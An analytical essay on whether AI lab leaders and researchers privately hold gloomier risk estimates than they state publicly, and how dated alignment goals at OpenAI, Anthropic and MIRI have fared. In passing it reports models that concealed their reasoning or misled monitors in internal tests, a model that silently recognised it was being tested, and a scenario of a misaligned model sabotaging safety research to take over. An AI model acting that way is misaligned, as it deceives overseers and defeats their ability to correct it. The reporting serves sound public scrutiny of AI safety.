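The best evidence that someone's private estimate differs from their public one is a private statement and a public statement by the same person, about the same quantity, from about the same date. If the person, quantity or date differs, there is usually an innocent explanation. A chief executive who sounds hopeful on stage and an engineer who sounds desperate in a leaked chat may simply disagree. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction on television and a 30% chance of "disaster" over dinner can be honest both times, because disaster covers more outcomes. A researcher who writes a gloomy memo in March and a cheerful post in December may have seen better results in between.

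Private statements also have audiences. Someone writing a memo to ask their employer to spend more on safety has a reason to sound worried, while a manager reassuring a nervous recruit has a reason to sound calm. Diaries and anonymous surveys come closest to what people would say if nothing depended on their answers. But because the surveys of safety researchers are anonymous, nobody can compare each respondent's answers with what that person was saying in public.

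### Three statements in September 2026

The episode that did most to convince the public of a gap began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He very probably announced it on Tuesday 8 September. The Associated Press story by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, gives Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives Monday. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* dates Evan Hubinger's reply to Tuesday. X also builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and the number on Hubinger's reply corresponds to about 6:30 that evening in California, which fits an announcement earlier the same day.

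Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing to build advanced AI first because they trusted nobody else to do it. He also wrote that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

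Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also admitted that the company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on the way to having one.

Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted later that night in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that concern about this rises with seniority. In his account, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from giving up the work. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

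Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke publicly within days. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published on 13 September, quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks and "We need to slow down." In the first remark he accuses a whole industry, so it doesn't show whether a particular person's private estimate differed from their public one, even though it sounds like an insider confirming the charge of concealment.

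### Amodei's numbers

Anthropic does not seem to have been hiding a belief that AI might kill everyone, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly given substantial odds of catastrophe. In 2023 he told a podcast host that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization might be between 10% and 25%. He was counting misuse and conflict between countries as well as failures of the models. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he gave 25% at a public event in Washington in September 2025, after saying that he hated the term p(doom). He gave 75% for things going "really, really well". The two figures leave no room for a mediocre future, so he probably didn't mean them to be precise.

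These numbers are close to Hubinger's, but Hubinger was estimating only the chance of extinction within ten years. For Amodei to agree with even Hubinger's minimum of 10%, extinction within a decade would have to make up 40% of the bad outcomes if his total is 25%, and all of them if his total is 10%. He doesn't seem to have published such a breakdown, so his public figures are compatible with his being as worried about extinction as Hubinger, or much less worried. Hubinger's figure is only a lower limit, since "greater than 10 percent" would be true for someone who believed 11% or 60%.

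Amodei was much less direct on television. In September 2026 Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2026) complains that Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately. Soares writes that the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high".

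Soares thinks the companies should not be building superintelligence at all, so he is not a neutral judge of Amodei's tone. Still, few viewers who heard Amodei say "not all that high" would have guessed that he had put the chance at one in four a year earlier. His estimate could have fallen since then, but this seems unlikely, because in the same month he told CBS that the speed of AI development was a "warning sign".

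Amodei made both statements in public, so they can't establish what he privately believes. They suggest that he adjusts his wording to his audience, since he gave politicians and journalists at a conference a number and gave television viewers a comforting phrase. He has long expressed both alarm and optimism. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a long essay he wrote in January to jar people who were underestimating the danger, and reports that he nonetheless insisted he was optimistic.

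Even Soares doesn't allege that company leaders keep a secret estimate. He writes that they often admit to a substantial risk of superintelligence wiping everyone out. He objects that Anthropic communicates evasively and doesn't act as its leaders' stated beliefs require. He argues that someone who builds such a technology because others would build it worse has a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances. This is a serious criticism, but one could accept all of it and still think that Amodei's 25% estimate was sincere.

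### The missing plan

The public probably learned more from Hubinger's remark about the plan than from his percentage, though parts of the remark weren't new. Anthropic had written in a 2023 statement of its views on safety that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Jan Leike, in a hopeful post in January 2026, called the hardest part of the problem unsolved. Hubinger added his view that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to have a plan, and he was as well placed as anyone to judge that.

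Leike and Hubinger, two senior alignment researchers at Anthropic, disagree about whether the company has a plan. Leike had described a rough plan to build an AI that people can trust to do the remaining research. Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. Yet in a discussion beneath his November 2025 essay, he said the main hope was a similar scheme, in which each aligned model helps people align the next, and gave it a reasonable chance of working. He could hold both views because the scheme is a way of looking for a solution, and nobody knows yet what the solution would be.

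Anthropic's official statements that summer dealt with nearer-term questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This statement was about the models Anthropic already had, though a casual reader might have concluded from it that alignment was under control. Hubinger was talking about systems far beyond those models, so both could be right.

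On this evidence, the September gap was mainly a difference in audience and emphasis. People who read Anthropic's longer documents and its researchers' posts could already have learned nearly everything in Hubinger's reply, but most people don't read those. Axios described millions of people discovering that week that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction, and reported over 110 million views for Coxon's post. Anthropic had alluded to deadly risk to a mass audience in the July commercial that Landymore described, but viewers couldn't learn from a shot of headstones how likely the company thinks disaster is, or whether it knows how to prevent one.

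The emphasis matters because people may react differently to "25% chance of things going badly" than to "we have no plan yet." A listener can take the percentage as a general remark about a risky world in which careful companies are doing what they can. The lack of a plan is a fact about the company's own work, so people can reasonably ask what the company intends to do about it.

### Why senior staff might worry more

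Marks's remark about seniority may be the strongest evidence of a gap between private and public estimates, because senior people decide what a company says. If they were the most worried and the official statements stayed calm, they would be understating their own worry in public.

He gave no figures, however, and it isn't clear whether he meant Anthropic or AI companies in general. Senior employees may also be more worried because of who joined first. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Early employees have had the most time to rise, so senior employees would tend to be more worried even if nobody had learned anything alarming on the job.

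The less ordinary explanation is that senior staff see results from unreleased models before their colleagues do. Anthropic could test this by comparing how worried its long-serving and recently hired managers are. If the recent hires were just as worried, early recruitment from the safety community couldn't fully explain the managers' concern.

Marks's remark also gives some reason for hope, which headlines tended to leave out. If worry rises with seniority, the thousands of more junior employees are less worried than their managers, and presumably less worried than Hubinger. A poll of the whole company might therefore produce a less alarming number than the one that made the news.

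### An internal document that became public

Hubinger's November 2025 essay is the closest thing from Anthropic to a public statement with a matching private one. He had written a version for colleagues about a month earlier. Outsiders can't check what he changed, because the internal version is not public. But the published essay says that alignment remains hard and unsolved, so it is hard to see it as an attempt to reassure anyone.

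In the discussion that followed, he said he worried most about sabotage of safety research. If people used a misaligned model to design its successor, he said, it could align the successor to itself and leave taking over the world to that more capable system, even if it couldn't do so on its own. He also disclosed, from first-hand experience, that Anthropic still relied extensively on people reviewing models directly to catch alignment problems. But he gave each of his scenarios less than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, and thought it quite plausible that things would just work out.

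Hubinger's figure of more than 10% the following September fits these answers. The earlier answers do not imply a low estimate, because several scenarios that are each somewhat less than 50% likely can together make catastrophe likely. So there is no sign that his public view in 2025 was more optimistic than his private one, although far fewer people saw it than saw his reply to Coxon.

Leike is a better candidate for a real gap between private and public estimates, because the worried memo he wrote in early 2025 wasn't public until his worry had eased. But he disclosed it himself, which people trying to conceal their beliefs don't usually do.

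### Doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026 a news report made a broader claim about what staff privately think. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), the models had been hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. They had at times concealed how they reached their answers, or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The article also reports that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

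Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but few compared with the thousands of people who work at the two companies. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes the report's opening, which calls them "familiar with the internal debates", so they may not all be employees. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. Suppose one employee in ten is badly worried, and each of them is twenty times as likely to talk as a calmer colleague. The share of worried people among the sources would then be

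(0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 2 ÷ 2.9,

or about 69%. A careful reporter could hear mostly alarm from a mostly calm company. The story is good evidence that a substantial number of people are worried, but it can't show what share of the staff they are.

The sources were also discussing whether particular models are safe to release, not whether anyone will solve alignment in time. A researcher might think releasing a model this winter would be reckless and still expect a solution in a few years.

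The companies had already made some of this public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers an August report in which Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. That month OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI raised serious unresolved safety questions about systems that help build their successors. In October Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its ability to measure alignment might decline.

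The public and private accounts may differ on why a model was held back. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions for research without intending to release them, and that Model 2 was one of these, which makes the decision sound routine. If Model 2 was among the models that employees later called too dangerous to release, then the August explanation was true but left out something important. But the employees may have meant newer models, since the companies had three months to train them. Most likely, many staff were more worried than their employers sounded, though nobody outside the companies can estimate how much more.

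### Documents from OpenAI's founders

Lawsuits can produce dated messages from named people who didn't expect the public to read them, which reporters rarely get. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, has made many such documents public, but they contain less about alignment than one might hope. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the lawyers had more reason to look for messages about money and control than for anyone's estimate of the odds that alignment would succeed.

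One decent comparison is between what Sam Altman wrote publicly and privately in 2015. In February he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Nothing in the email suggests that he privately considered the danger invented or exaggerated. But he was proposing a project to a rich man who feared Google's AI work, so he had reason to tailor even this private message to its reader. He also didn't estimate in the email how likely anyone was to make AI safe.

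Greg Brockman's private notes are closer to ideal evidence, but they concern OpenAI's structure rather than the odds of solving alignment. In November 2017, while negotiating that structure with Musk, Brockman wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. If they turned OpenAI into a different kind of company three months later, he wrote, "it was a lie". OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes out of context. Like Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email about openness and recruiting, the notes suggest that the founders' private thinking could differ from what they told others about how the organization would run. A similar note about the odds of solving alignment would be strong evidence on whether private estimates differ from public ones, but none seems to have become public.

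Rolling Stone reported in 2017, when Musk was still on OpenAI's board, that he had told staff at his company Neuralink there was perhaps a 5–10% chance of making AI safe. He was about as gloomy in public. That July he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. By 2025, according to Axios, he had publicly put his p(doom) as high as 20%. The two figures can't be compared, because he gave them eight years apart and in answer to different questions.

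### Google DeepMind and the nonprofits

Almost all the evidence about Google DeepMind comes from public statements. In 2011, before Google bought the company, its co-founder Shane Legg told an interviewer that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, has publicly put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Any of them may privately believe something else, but nobody seems to have published a memo or message that would show it.

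MIRI is a reasonably good example of a private estimate that was gloomier than the public one. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky told a small invited group in an online discussion that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's latest strategy update, from December 2020, was milder, although in it MIRI admitted that its main research project had largely failed. For about two months, the group had heard a gloomier assessment than donors had, until MIRI published a lightly edited transcript of the discussion in November.

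A nonprofit that raises money to avert a disaster has reason to make the disaster sound likely, so people who work there could be more hopeful in private than in public. Most of the MIRI answers in the anonymous 2021 survey were less bleak than Yudkowsky's public post the next year, but they may have come from people other than him. No well-documented case of one person being more hopeful in private seems to have surfaced.

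The absence of reports that people are more optimistic in private than in public is weaker evidence than it looks, because hidden optimism is less likely to be reported than hidden fear. A worried employee may resign and say publicly that colleagues are hiding their fears, despite the personal sacrifice, because lives might depend on it. An employee is unlikely to resign to reveal that colleagues are secretly relaxed, and few editors would run the story. If a campaigner put the chance of catastrophe at 95% in public and 60% among friends, the friends would probably not think it worth reporting.

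### What an institution "really thinks"

Much of what people hear about private estimates is secondhand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Even if he is reporting their views accurately, they may not be representative, because people tend to know those who share their concerns, and a researcher who thinks highly of Anthropic is less likely to dwell on its faults with one of its public critics. His remark is also about which company is the most dangerous, so someone could agree with it and still think the total danger is quite low.

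Claims that a powerful institution secretly agrees with the speaker deserve particular suspicion. Insiders are often polite to visitors and stress what they have in common. Visitors want to believe that their arguments are working, and they gain some standing by appearing to have access. All of these pressures apply to a campaigner for a halt who reports that lab staff privately expect doom, and to an investor who reports that the same staff privately laugh at the idea. A claim that an institution privately *disagrees* with the speaker is somewhat more believable because fewer of these pressures apply. It is still subject to bias, because a powerful opponent can help the speaker raise money and spread alarm.

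People can believe for years that an organization said what they hoped to hear. Many people in the AI safety community believed that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When they later argued about whether it had broken its word, one of them said that some Anthropic employees had the same impression. A sceptic replied that an impression is much weaker than a commitment, and that wishful thinking could explain it even among employees. Neither side could quote Anthropic making the promise.

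Details also get lost as people repeat a claim. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, and then gave the ten-year figure as his own. The Information summarized this as a warning that his company believes AI could kill all humans within a decade, which attributes his time frame to Anthropic and leaves out the probability. This happened with a public post that anyone could look up, so a remark made at a party and repeated by someone with a point to make could change much more.

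Rivals' accounts are even less reliable evidence of what an organization privately believes. In emails from OpenAI's early years, Musk warned colleagues that DeepMind's philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. This is useful evidence of what Musk feared, but very little evidence of what anyone at DeepMind believed.

Former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic seem not to have published any message in which a leader gave odds of success far from the ones that leader gave in public. Since 2024 both companies have released most people from promises not to criticize them, and several who left each company were angry and eager to warn the public. The lack of such a message makes a large gap that many insiders know about less likely, but it can't rule out a modest one, because people rarely write these numbers down.

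| Case | Public claim | Private evidence | Direction of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023–2026 | 10–25%, later 25%, for things going very badly; "not all that high" on television | No private statement available | Unknown; he sounds calmer to a mass audience |
| Anthropic staff, September 2026 | In August the company called a pause unnecessary if it followed its safeguards | Hubinger and Marks, posting publicly: over 10% for extinction, no plan yet, senior staff more worried | Some staff more worried than the company sounded |
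| Hubinger, late 2025 | Alignment remains hard and unsolved | An unpublished internal version from a month before | None visible |
| Leike, 2025 | Earlier optimism, not withdrawn | A worried internal memo, disclosed in January 2026 | More worried in private for some months |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Anthropic called Model 2 a routine experiment; OpenAI slowed Astra over possible "critical" capabilities | More than two dozen anonymous sources, reported by Mills | Many staff more worried; size unknown |
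| Altman, 2015 | AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity | Email to Musk: AI is almost certainly unstoppable, so someone other than Google should build it first | None visible on the danger |
| Musk, 2017 | AI is a fundamental risk to civilization | Told staff there was a 5–10% chance of making it safe | None visible |
| Google and DeepMind | Legg: 5% to 50%; Pichai: optimistic, but the risk is "pretty high" | No matching private statement | Unknown |
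| Yudkowsky, 2021 | MIRI's main project has largely failed | Told a private discussion that things looked "incredibly grim" | Gloomier in private for about two months |

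## How earlier optimistic statements turned out

Messages that would reveal someone's private estimate rarely become public, but when a public statement gives a date, anyone can compare it with what happened by then. Alignment organizations have made few such statements, and most of those are goals. Goals are hard to score as predictions because people sometimes aim for things they don't expect to achieve.

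### OpenAI's four-year goal

The best-known example is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that the company had no way to control it. The Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would try to solve the core technical challenges in four years by first building an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike calling this "not a small amount".

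OpenAI hedged the goal, calling the plan "incredibly ambitious" and "not guaranteed to succeed", though it was optimistic that a concerted effort could solve the problem. In a footnote, it set itself the demanding test of convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had a solution. If it fell short, it hoped its findings would at least help others plan. The goal had a date and outside judges, which made it better defined than most in the field.

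Leike gave Filan a rough schedule. The team should know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have mostly finished building the researcher by mid-2026. He said the work would take longer if AI models weren't capable enough to help, but the problem would also be less urgent. If the models were good enough and the team still failed, he said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

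OpenAI closed the team before any of these dates arrived. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

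Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said it got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish some research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike in public, thanking him and describing an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

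It is hard to say how badly OpenAI broke its promise. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 5% of the total each year or very little until the fourth year. Spread evenly over 48 months, the 20% would have come to a little over 4% by the time the team closed. The sources compared the team's budget with the full 20%, so we can't tell from their account how far the team was behind that slower schedule. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem, not to one team, and in principle it has until July 2027 to use it. But OpenAI refused routine requests and then closed the team, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the announcement.

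Superalignment's research goal isn't due until July 2027. Leike is still pursuing much the same plan at Anthropic, where he wrote in January 2026 that the automated researcher was in sight. So the technical forecast may yet turn out to be reasonable, even though OpenAI gave up on the team within a year. Leike's 85% in 2023 was probably the chance that the plan would work if someone carried it out. An outsider also needed the chance that OpenAI would carry it out. If that was 40%, say, OpenAI's chance of succeeding this way was 0.85 × 0.4, or 34%.

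### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a more complete tool, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years (2030 to 2035).

Amodei based his hopes on recent results. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. In one exercise, a group deliberately gave a model a fault and several others worked out what it was, some of them using interpretability tools. But he called the remaining task Herculean and worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready. The essay also invited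 readers to apply for jobs on the team.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind soon replied with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which argued against his own earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He first presented the post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability was the *only* reliable path, then corrected it after noticing that Amodei hadn't made that claim. People scoring a claim years later should go back to the original wording, since even a specialist misremembered this one within weeks.

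*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. For years the team's main aim had been to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Over the past year it had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because Claude and other systems had misbehaved in ways that needed investigating, and partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their reasoning. Lindsey also acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

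Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure its progress. Two leading teams have therefore lowered their expectations of the same approach, although in a field this small they may have influenced each other.

Anthropic may still meet its 2027 goal despite the change of course. The date has not passed, and the goal was to detect problems, which may not require a complete explanation. Researchers have made progress on detection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If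 the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured something about the activity. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

If "by 2027" means the beginning of that year, the goal looks almost certain to be missed, because Lindsey considers the new tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. If it means the end of the year, success still seems unlikely but is possible. Anthropic never said how it would measure "reliably" or "most", so people may disagree about the result even after the date has passed.

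Anthropic has met at least one dated safety goal. The goal was narrow, its deadline was less than a year away, and the researchers already had a technical path in mind. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It expressed "moderate confidence" that it would do so by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, nearly three months early. The company judged its own success, and the goal concerned misuse rather than alignment.

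### MIRI's changes of mind

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and originally meant to build superhuman AI itself. According to Ben Garfinkel's 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected in 2001 that the group's AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The group never got close, and Yudkowsky came to think that building such a system safely was far harder than he had assumed. The institute turned to theory.

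In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, the institute announced that it was exploring new research directions alongside agent foundations, its mathematical work on how an ideal decision-maker would reason. It planned to hire about ten researchers in two years. By the end of 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due in February. MIRI predicted its growth quite well, but that growth was partly under its control.

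Predictions about what the new staff would discover were less accurate. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected", and the institute scaled the work back. Nate Soares described this research as having largely failed. In a passage quoted in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, he added that the institute's leaders were "in a state of regrouping" and looking for plans that might still work.

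MIRI admitted failure when its finances were good and it wasn't running a fundraiser. A year earlier, during a fundraiser, it had given donors a more hopeful report. The need to raise money may have influenced that report, but another year of slow progress could also have led MIRI to honestly change its view. The admission is more credible than the earlier report because it could have cost MIRI future donations.

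By 2024 MIRI had given up on research as the main route to safety. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) thought the field very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. But MIRI had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI research for a long time (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). ChatGPT had made many people willing to discuss extinction, which helps explain MIRI's turn to communications and policy. By December MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

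Over two decades, MIRI lost its early confidence in its own research and moved its hopes to politics. This could mean that researchers become less optimistic as they learn how hard the problem is. But MIRI is one small organization whose leading thinkers have stayed much the same, so its changes of mind aren't independent tests of that idea. Leike also became more hopeful over part of the same period.

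### Pessimists have been wrong too

Some of MIRI's early hopes were based on a fear that also turned out to be mistaken. Garfinkel notes that in 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. He thought the best defence was to build a friendly superintelligence first. No such nanotechnology exists today. Yudkowsky has disowned many of his early views, and it would be unfair to judge his present arguments by them, but the episode shows that a person can overestimate both a danger and their own ability to prevent it.

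OpenAI's caution about GPT-2, an early text generator, is a milder case. In February 2019 the company withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In November it released the model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had only warned that misuse was possible, so this wasn't strictly a failed forecast, but anyone who took the warning as a forecast would have been too worried about that model.

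Pessimism can also rest on a technical belief. For years many interpretability researchers believed in superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have too few. Amodei's 2025 essay describes most neurons as an incoherent mixture for this reason. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but at least 99% do after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits if the field looks promising, and presents the idea as a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, Anthropic's team turned away from a full explanation just as one was becoming more feasible.

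People often can't agree on whether a pessimist was wrong. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that MIRI's thinkers had expected it to be hard to get human values into a form a machine could use, and that GPT-4's good grasp of everyday moral judgement was evidence against that view. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a smart AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Parts of the original texts support each reading, and nobody had written down a dated prediction that could have settled it.

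### What a missed target reveals about sincerity

If a target was meant as a forecast, missing it shows that the forecast was wrong. It is much weaker evidence about whether the speaker believed it, because sincere people often miss ambitious targets. Leike told Filan that his team chose four years partly because it wanted a very ambitious goal, and someone can honestly adopt such a goal while expecting to miss it.

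Suppose honest research teams miss four-year targets 80% of the time and teams that never believed in theirs miss them 95% of the time. A reader who begins with a 20% suspicion that a team is insincere should raise it, after a miss, to

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.19 ÷ 0.83,

or about 23%. A success would have told the reader more, because it would have cut the suspicion to about 6%.

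In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called a research push that they dated to 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. Such a judgment can be reasonable, since someone who funds ten projects with a 20% chance of success each should expect about eight to fail. But people who backed a failure also like to believe that it was a good bet.

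Broken promises about resources are better evidence about an organization's sincerity, because it controls its own budget. A company can sincerely believe it will solve alignment and be wrong, but it is harder to be sincerely wrong about whether it will hand over chips it already owns. The motives are still uncertain. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's compute problems got worse after the board crisis, when it had lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to fight for its share. That would fit a sincere promise that the company later abandoned. Another source said the problems existed from the beginning, which would look worse for OpenAI.

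### Why these cases can't set a discount

Here are the dated statements, with where each stood in early December 2026:

| Statement | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology able to wipe out humanity | 2010 at the latest | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: his group's AI surpasses people | 2005–2020 | Wrong |
| MIRI, 2017: about ten new researchers | End of 2019 | Eight, with a ninth due |
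| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of its compute for superalignment | July 2027 | Far less reached the team before it closed |
| OpenAI, 2023: core technical challenges solved | July 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2025: interpretability detects most problems | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2025: an "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, February 2026: better internal tests of its weapons safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met early |

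Very few rows are of any use to someone who wants to know how often hopeful alignment research succeeds. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast failed. MIRI's 2017 research programme also failed, though it had no deadline. Suppose these are two fair draws from a larger set of programmes, and that before seeing them a reader considered every success rate equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the true rate is below *x* is

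1 − (1 − *x*)^(*n* + 1).

After two failures in a row, the reader can be 90% confident only that the success rate is between about 2% and 63%. Twenty failures in a row would narrow the range to between about 0.2% and 13%.

The two cases are also unrepresentative, because both come from MIRI and people remember dramatic failures better than quiet successes. Even a success rate wouldn't tell readers how much to discount optimistic statements, because they would also need to know what chance of success the speakers gave. If a team gives itself a 20% chance and fails, the failure doesn't show that its forecast was wrong. Almost nobody in alignment has given a probability for a dated, checkable claim about their own research.

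### Builders of railways and bridges

Other fields have hundreds or thousands of cases. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compares the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Costs overran in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. The average was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates hadn't improved in 70 years.

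Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that promoters were lying. They argued that honest mistakes should go in both directions and that forecasters should learn from them. But Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that selection could produce the same pattern. If officials approve the projects that look cheapest, they will tend to pick those with underestimated costs, even when the estimates for all proposals are right on average. Researchers who join the agenda they think most promising overrate it for the same reason.

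Like these promoters, alignment teams ask other people for money before anyone can check the result. But engineers know that a railway can be built and are unsure about its price, while alignment researchers don't know whether their methods will work at all, which probably makes their forecasts less reliable. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds met both their budget and their schedule. Average cost overruns ranged from 1% for solar power, where builders repeat the same simple steps, to 238% for nuclear waste storage, which is much closer to the kind of one-off that aligning superintelligence would be.

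### People who start businesses

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% gave their own firm at least a seven in ten chance of success, and a third were certain it would succeed. Only 39% gave other businesses like theirs at least a seven in ten chance. Poorly prepared owners were about as confident as well-prepared ones.

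The study measured owners' hopes but didn't track how their firms did. About half of new American businesses close within five years, which suggests that many owners were too hopeful, though a business can close without failing. The comparison with similar firms is stronger evidence of excess optimism, because most owners can't have better odds than most businesses like theirs.

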